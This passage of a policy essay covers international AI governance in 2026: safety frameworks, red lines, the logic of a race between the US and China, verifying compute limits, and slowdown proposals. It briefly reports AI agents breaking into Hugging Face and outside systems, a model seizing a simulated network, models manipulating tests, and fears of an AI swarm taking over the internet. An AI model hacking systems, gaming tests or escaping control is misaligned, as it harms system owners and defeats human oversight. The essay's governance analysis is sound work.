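The promise to stop has proved less durable. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, reasoning that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will lead AI development. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

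Critics objected to Anthropic's change. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitments as evidence. Anthropic's reasoning has some basis, because a company that pauses does bear the whole disadvantage itself. But if every company reasons this way, voluntary thresholds will fail when competition is fiercest, which is when they matter most. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and governments to slow development together, and eventually to include China.

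The European Code preserves part of the Seoul promise. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code, which forbids companies to proceed while risks are unacceptable and has no general exception for companies whose rivals are less careful. Companies still write the criteria for unacceptable risk, but they have to explain them to a regulator.

### Red lines

Some scientists and politicians want governments to set the limits instead. Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do or that nobody should use AI to do. As of December 2026, they had not done so. Uuk reports that the EU was pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

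The campaign's examples include two kinds of limit. Some ban uses, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Governments can ban a use without knowing what future models will be able to do, because the ban applies to the people who use them. Other limits apply to what the system itself does, such as copying itself without permission, and these require someone to test whether a model can do it or is inclined to.

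The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a more technical list in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. They named five red lines:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- taking actions that unduly increase its own power
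- substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

The fourth line shows how hard such limits are to apply. The statement says that no AI system should "be able to" carry out such an attack. Two years later, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network without help, so it arguably had the forbidden capability. But AISI's network had no defenders, and nobody lost any money. The statement did not specify a test to settle this, or say who should act if a model failed it.

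### Chinese frameworks

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute backed by the Chinese government, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early signs that a model is approaching them. Models in the green zone need only routine precautions. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and approval before release, and those in the red zone should not go ahead unless the developer can reduce the danger.

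The two organisations tried the framework on recent Chinese and Western models. None crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow zone for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers could not rule that out for biological and chemical risks. The hacking result was outdated nine months later, when Mythos Preview appeared.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has a separate framework. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva security-policy centre GCSP, says the framework has a special tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP. South Korea's AI law and an American draft bill use about the same figure. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore face the EU's stricter duties but fall below the approximate level used in South Korea and China. Both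 Chinese frameworks are guidance, and much of China's binding AI law concerns the content models produce.

The dangers on the main lists overlap more than the thresholds do.

| Danger | EU Code | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Beijing red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | Yes | No |
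| Collusion between AI agents | Not among the four compulsory dangers | Tested in 2025 | No |

GCSP overstates the agreement when it says that "nobody disputes" the first four risks, especially loss of control, which the same commentary calls the most debated. The lists are also not fully independent, because the same experts influence several of them. Bengio, for example, helped write the European Code and signed the Beijing statement.

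Still, the overlap gives negotiators a starting point. The two governments can agree that a model shouldn't help terrorists make a pathogen without accepting each other's views on censorship or privacy. They would still need a common test and a common score, and institutes using the same method have already disagreed on this.

### Dangers that are on nobody's list

A list of known dangers can't include one that nobody has thought of, and critics see this as a basic flaw in any agreement on thresholds. A developer could release a model that passes every test for the listed dangers but has a dangerous skill that isn't on the list.

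The objection is weaker if the list names harms instead of skills. The size and timing of Mythos Preview's hacking ability were a surprise, but governments had been discussing AI-assisted cyberattacks for years. There are far fewer kinds of catastrophe than ways to cause one, and a rule against models that could disable a power grid covers even methods that nobody has invented yet, although testers still have to discover that a model has this ability.

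Some skills also lead to a familiar harm in an unfamiliar way. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 were mathematical, so the models that found them might never have crossed a threshold based on breaking into networks, even though the discovery threatened the same systems.

Early signs can help with this. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that governments agree on indicators that would slow or pause specified development work *before* a model becomes dangerous. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who chaired the risk group of an international body against money laundering, suggests watching for:

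- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or hacking skills
- unusual increases in computing
- methods that make it harder for people to see what a model is doing

Most of these indicators do not depend on guessing the next dangerous skill. If AI is doing much more of the research, or developers can no longer follow a model's reasoning, surprises of every kind become more likely. But the same signs accompany ordinary progress. Companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, so a vague indicator would apply to all of them, and a government would be tempted to invoke it only against foreign competitors. Negotiators would have to set a numerical threshold for each indicator and agree in advance what reaching it would require.

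The other answer is to impose general duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* introduces its list of systemic risks with the words "include, but are not limited to". The Code obliges companies to look for dangers beyond the four compulsory ones, so a developer that finds a new danger can't use its absence from the list as an excuse.

It is difficult to show that a developer searched thoroughly enough. A company that has spent two days on open-ended testing and one that has spent two months can both report that they found nothing. Regulators could make the duty easier to enforce by setting a minimum amount of such testing, giving part of it to outsiders, and requiring the company to hand over the logs. The Code already requires companies to give some independent evaluators access, after release, to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Extending that access to the months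 before release would let evaluators look for the capability in ways the company might not try, while it could still hold the model back.

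## Verifying an agreement between rivals

The European Commission can demand documents from an AI company and fine it for breaking the rules. The United States and China have no such power over each other, so any limit they agree on depends on verification, the means by which each checks that the other is complying.

### Why both sides race

Suppose each government can either hold back its most dangerous AI development or race ahead. The scores in the table for each outcome are invented, and higher is better. Each cell gives the American score first and the Chinese score second.

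| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both governments prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to a race (2 each). But if China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the term for AI companies, which face the same choice.

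Suppose the two governments sign an agreement and can check on each other. If one cheats in secret and the other finds out in time, the agreement collapses and both race, so the cheater gets 2 instead of 4. If the chance of discovery is d, cheating is worth 4(1 − d) + 2d on average, or 4 − 2d. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so a government gains by cheating only if d is below 50%. If discovery also brings sanctions that take 1 point from the cheater, this threshold falls to 33%.

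The chance of discovery needed to deter cheating depends heavily on how much a government values winning. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world might score winning alone at 10. Cheating is then worth 10 − 8d, where d is the chance of discovery, and d must be above about 88% to deter it.

Even perfect detection doesn't guarantee restraint. A government that expects its rival to race openly still does better by racing too, so both have to start holding back at about the same time.

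Beliefs about the danger can change the best choice as much as detection does. Suppose racing, even by one country, has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that both sides score at −20. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20, or 1.6, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat on a partner that was holding back, but its rival would still want to know whether the government held that belief.

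### What each side could check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with the most detailed plan for verification. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt frontier AI development. They favour such a treaty, so they may be optimistic about how practical the checks are.

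| Check | What it reveals | What it misses | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and locations | How much computing a country could have | Smuggled chips, and old ones with no record | Partly, for new chips |
| Data centres and power use | Large sites | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Yes, for large sites |
| Records of training runs | Compute, data and methods | Runs that nobody recorded | Inside companies, but not between rivals |
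| Inspectors | What is happening at a known site | Sites that nobody has declared or found | At some companies, but not between rivals |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Sometimes, in open societies |

Advanced chips are the easiest thing to count because few companies can make them. An agreement could require each manufacturer to report every sale and each buyer to report where the chips are. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would have police and intelligence agencies search for them using sales records, power data and surprise inspections. They reject voluntary registration because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. China's growing ability to make its own chips makes the search harder, since foreign suppliers have no record of them.

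How much a power meter reveals depends on the size of the training run. The table estimates what a 100-day run would need using Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022. It assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
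| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |

A 40-megawatt site needs a large grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A site using 0.4 megawatts could look like an office building. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same training run becomes easier to hide each year. Power readings and satellite images can't show whether a known data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

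Training records could show whether a developer has kept to the agreement. Developers routinely log their runs and save snapshots of the weights. An inspector could pick two snapshots, repeat the training from the first, and check that the result matched the second. This would catch a false log but not a missing one. The inspector would need the weights, the data and the code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets.

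For now, inspectors would have to be physically present. Scher and colleagues say that methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and that an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update the chips' software. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips will reduce the need for visits, but these mechanisms still need development.

Whistleblowers can expose activity that monitoring equipment doesn't record. In late 2025, MIRI's researchers estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the skills for the research they want to restrict, few enough for governments to interview. Information gets out of American companies, though often late. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months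 before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff on a secret military project, in either country, would take a much greater risk by speaking out.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If each of the five had an independent 20% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, at least one would succeed 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). That would deter cheating in the first example above, but not when winning is worth 10. The checks aren't fully independent, because a government that hides chips from the sales register will hide them from inspectors too.

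### Counting chips does not measure capability

Arms control has had a similar problem before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. Both then fitted more warheads to each missile, so their warhead numbers grew despite the freeze.

Better training methods could also undermine a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, which sixteen H100 chips could perform in about three weeks. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

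A model can also gain a capability from changes made after its main training, which use far less compute. The tool-use fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues studied took about 0.1% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, that is 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could do in about two weeks. Satellites and power meters would not detect a training run that small.

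Reinforcement learning, which may explain Mythos Preview's hacking skill, can also be hard for inspectors to detect. Much of the computing goes into running the model on practice tasks, which can look like ordinary customer use from outside.

Some new capabilities appear without further training, because a longer token budget or a better prompt can bring out a skill the model already had. A country could keep every promise about compute and still discover a dangerous capability in a model it trained before the agreement.

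Testing models directly would measure capability, but a government with something to hide could submit a weaker version or one it had trained to fail. Joint tests work when both sides want to know the answer. Between rivals, a test shows only what the submitted model can do, and models that stay in the laboratory go untested.

### A draft treaty to halt development

The MIRI draft tries to close these gaps by restricting chips, training and research together. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every intellectual task, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and every other country would face pressure to join.

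| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule | A past model in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Smaller versions of GPT-3 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | GPT-3 |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | PaLM, DeepSeek-R1 |

The ban starts at a tenth of the threshold for the EU's stricter duties. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous capability, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. Existing models would stay in use.

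Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. This limit makes sense given the thresholds because, on the same assumptions as before, 16 H100s could do 10^22 FLOP of training in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24.

That protection would disappear within a few years if training methods kept improving, so the draft also restricts research into better methods. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The MIRI researchers call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think they are necessary in this case.

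Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If someone still tried to build superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which could include sabotage or military force. That threat might stop a small country, but it is much less credible against either of the two leading members, because both have nuclear weapons. The main penalties for them would be sanctions and the collapse of the agreement.

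Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of the draft agreement. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could leak secrets. Governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers, although the draft's supporters think unchecked superintelligence would concentrate power even more. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will does not exist.

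The draft assumes that governments act before developers have trained a dangerous model. If they act later, according to the draft, they would also have to control how people *run* models, which would require more invasive measures. For hacking, it is probably too late to act before such a model exists. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and a ban on new training would leave it as dangerous as it is now. The plan to interview researchers is also less useful now, because AI does a growing share of the research.

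So the draft is better suited to preventing much more powerful AI than to handling the capabilities that alarmed governments in 2026. Its chip register could help with both, and governments could set one up without accepting the ban. Scher and colleagues themselves suggest a staged approach, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### What AI workers asked for in July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks for much less. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. It asks the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of such research, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

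Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts believe no company can credibly slow down alone, and that companies want a neutral, government-backed way to verify that all of them are slowing down. The request, whose signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

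OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but only a small share of their employees signed it. One count, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the signatories at 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. In the same article, MIRI's Nate Soares complained that the statement understated the danger and that "security measures" would be futile against AI that was improving itself.

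The modest wording was probably a strength, because people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree that governments should know how. But it leaves open how to do so, which is the difficult part. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that nobody has said how pacing would work, so opponents attack measures that supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability appears in a given jurisdiction. This would limit capability itself, which inspectors find hardest to check.

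### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

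His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. They would need government help, partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
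3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with evaluators on these terms. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, opposed it.

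President Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said "whoever wins AI, wins". In NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate. White House adviser David Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

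Sacks ignores the payoff table, in which a company that holds back alone gets the worst score. But he is right about precautions that also benefit the company. As he noted, a developer whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous liability claims.

The Chinese government was no more receptive. In his essay, Amodei had asked for talks with China and for continued US restrictions on its access to advanced chips. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report his warning that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger". A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. To Beijing, the offer looked like a request to stay behind the United States. Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel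 for AI incidents, but it places no limits on AI development.

In place of regulation, Trump got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page accord on 29 September. Basu reports that it calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and that Trump described it as "morally binding". It is voluntary and covers only American companies, so it gives China no assurance.

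Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the accord in November and proposed legislation. The legislation would include mandatory risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still opposes a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

Embedded evaluators are the part most relevant to verification, because they can see changes in training methods that don't show up in chip counts. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), a political communication scholar, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because a government can punish the bank. The objection holds for a voluntary scheme, but a law like the one Amodei now proposes could answer it. Trust between countries would remain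 a problem, because Beijing has little reason to trust an American evaluator whom an American company invited in.

### Secrets that inspectors would see

The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. The United States sees no reason to restrict its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. American companies would also be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors, because one dishonest inspector could copy the weights and give away years of work.

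The checks that expose the fewest secrets also reveal the least about capability. Counting the chips in a building gives away little, but it shows only what the owner could do with them. Repeating part of a training run shows exactly what the owner did, but it requires access to nearly everything a rival would want to steal. Negotiators can start with chips and electricity use, though measuring these will miss capability gains from better methods and later fine-tuning.

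### Who would gain from a pause

Johnson fears that a pause would let China overtake the United States, while Beijing suspects that it is a plan to hold China back. Both fears are reasonable, because a pause would preserve the leader's advantage if everyone respected it, but would benefit a side that secretly broke it.

How quickly inspectors catch cheating matters as much as whether they catch it. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, roughly the lead that Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025. If China cheats at full speed and American inspectors take a year to notice, China ends up six months ahead. If they notice within three months, the United States still leads by three. If the United States cheats instead, its lead grows, so China also needs fast detection and has less room for error.

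A slowdown could also help particular companies. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Sacks suspects "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape rules that hold back newer rivals. These are good reasons for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but they don't explain why the companies it was beating also supported a slowdown.

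The AI Futures Project argues that one country's restraint can also hold back its rival, because Chinese companies have less to copy or steal if American companies build weaker models. This would narrow the gap between the scores for racing alone and for mutual restraint. The argument applies less to skills that Chinese developers can build themselves, as Z.ai did when it deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find exploits.

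Leicht raises a different worry, that after a complete halt the world might have to resume development under worse conditions. For example, chips could have spread to more countries by then, leaving more developers to watch.

### Whether a crisis has to come first

Wilkinson and colleagues think that governments may cooperate only after a disaster has made inaction unacceptable. Their examples include Chernobyl, after which governments agreed on rules for nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter international standards for banks. The 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led governments to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies. They warn that a crisis can also produce a disjointed response, as COVID-19 did.

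They published this in March 2026, and the following summer was a modest test of the argument. AI agents broke into real systems but did little damage. Within about two months, the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel and American companies had signed their accord. Neither agreement included a way to verify restraint between the two countries. Such limited agreements after a small crisis fit the argument, although the Trump–Xi meeting was already planned.

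Governments sometimes ban a weapon before anyone deploys it, as they did in 1967 with nuclear weapons in orbit. That ban was easier to reach than an AI agreement would be, because neither superpower depended on orbital nuclear weapons, whereas today's superpowers depend on AI for economic growth and military strength.

Governments also can't build the means of verification overnight once a crisis begins. If no one knows where the chips are by then, finding them could take years. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties now and invest in testing and hardware controls, so that leaders have something workable to adopt. The American think tank IFP similarly recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with AI institutes develop the technical capacity for them.

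### A pact without trust

Wagman argues that the United States and China can make an agreement without trusting each other or sharing values. They need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid and which warning signs should make both slow down. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but thinks it is enough to make cheating so easy to detect and so heavily penalized that keeping the agreement is the better choice. This is the calculation behind the payoff table, and negotiators can change both the chance of discovery and the penalty.

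The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, can't fine countries with weak controls, but it publishes lists of them, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier. Breaking an AI agreement could likewise have consequences without a powerful enforcer if chip makers and cloud companies refused to supply developers that had turned inspectors away.

Wagman's approach is most convincing for promises that outsiders can check. A promise about publishing weights is much easier to verify than a promise to slow down whenever AI does too much of its own research, because the latter depends on facts inside the laboratory, where detection is weakest. In August, Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. The two governments could require developers to hold back any model that writes exploits as well as GLM-5.3 for 135 days, the longest that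 Anthropic gives maintainers before publishing a flaw. Anyone online could see if a developer published early, so no inspector would have to enter a data centre. The rule would not cover models that a company or an army keeps for itself.
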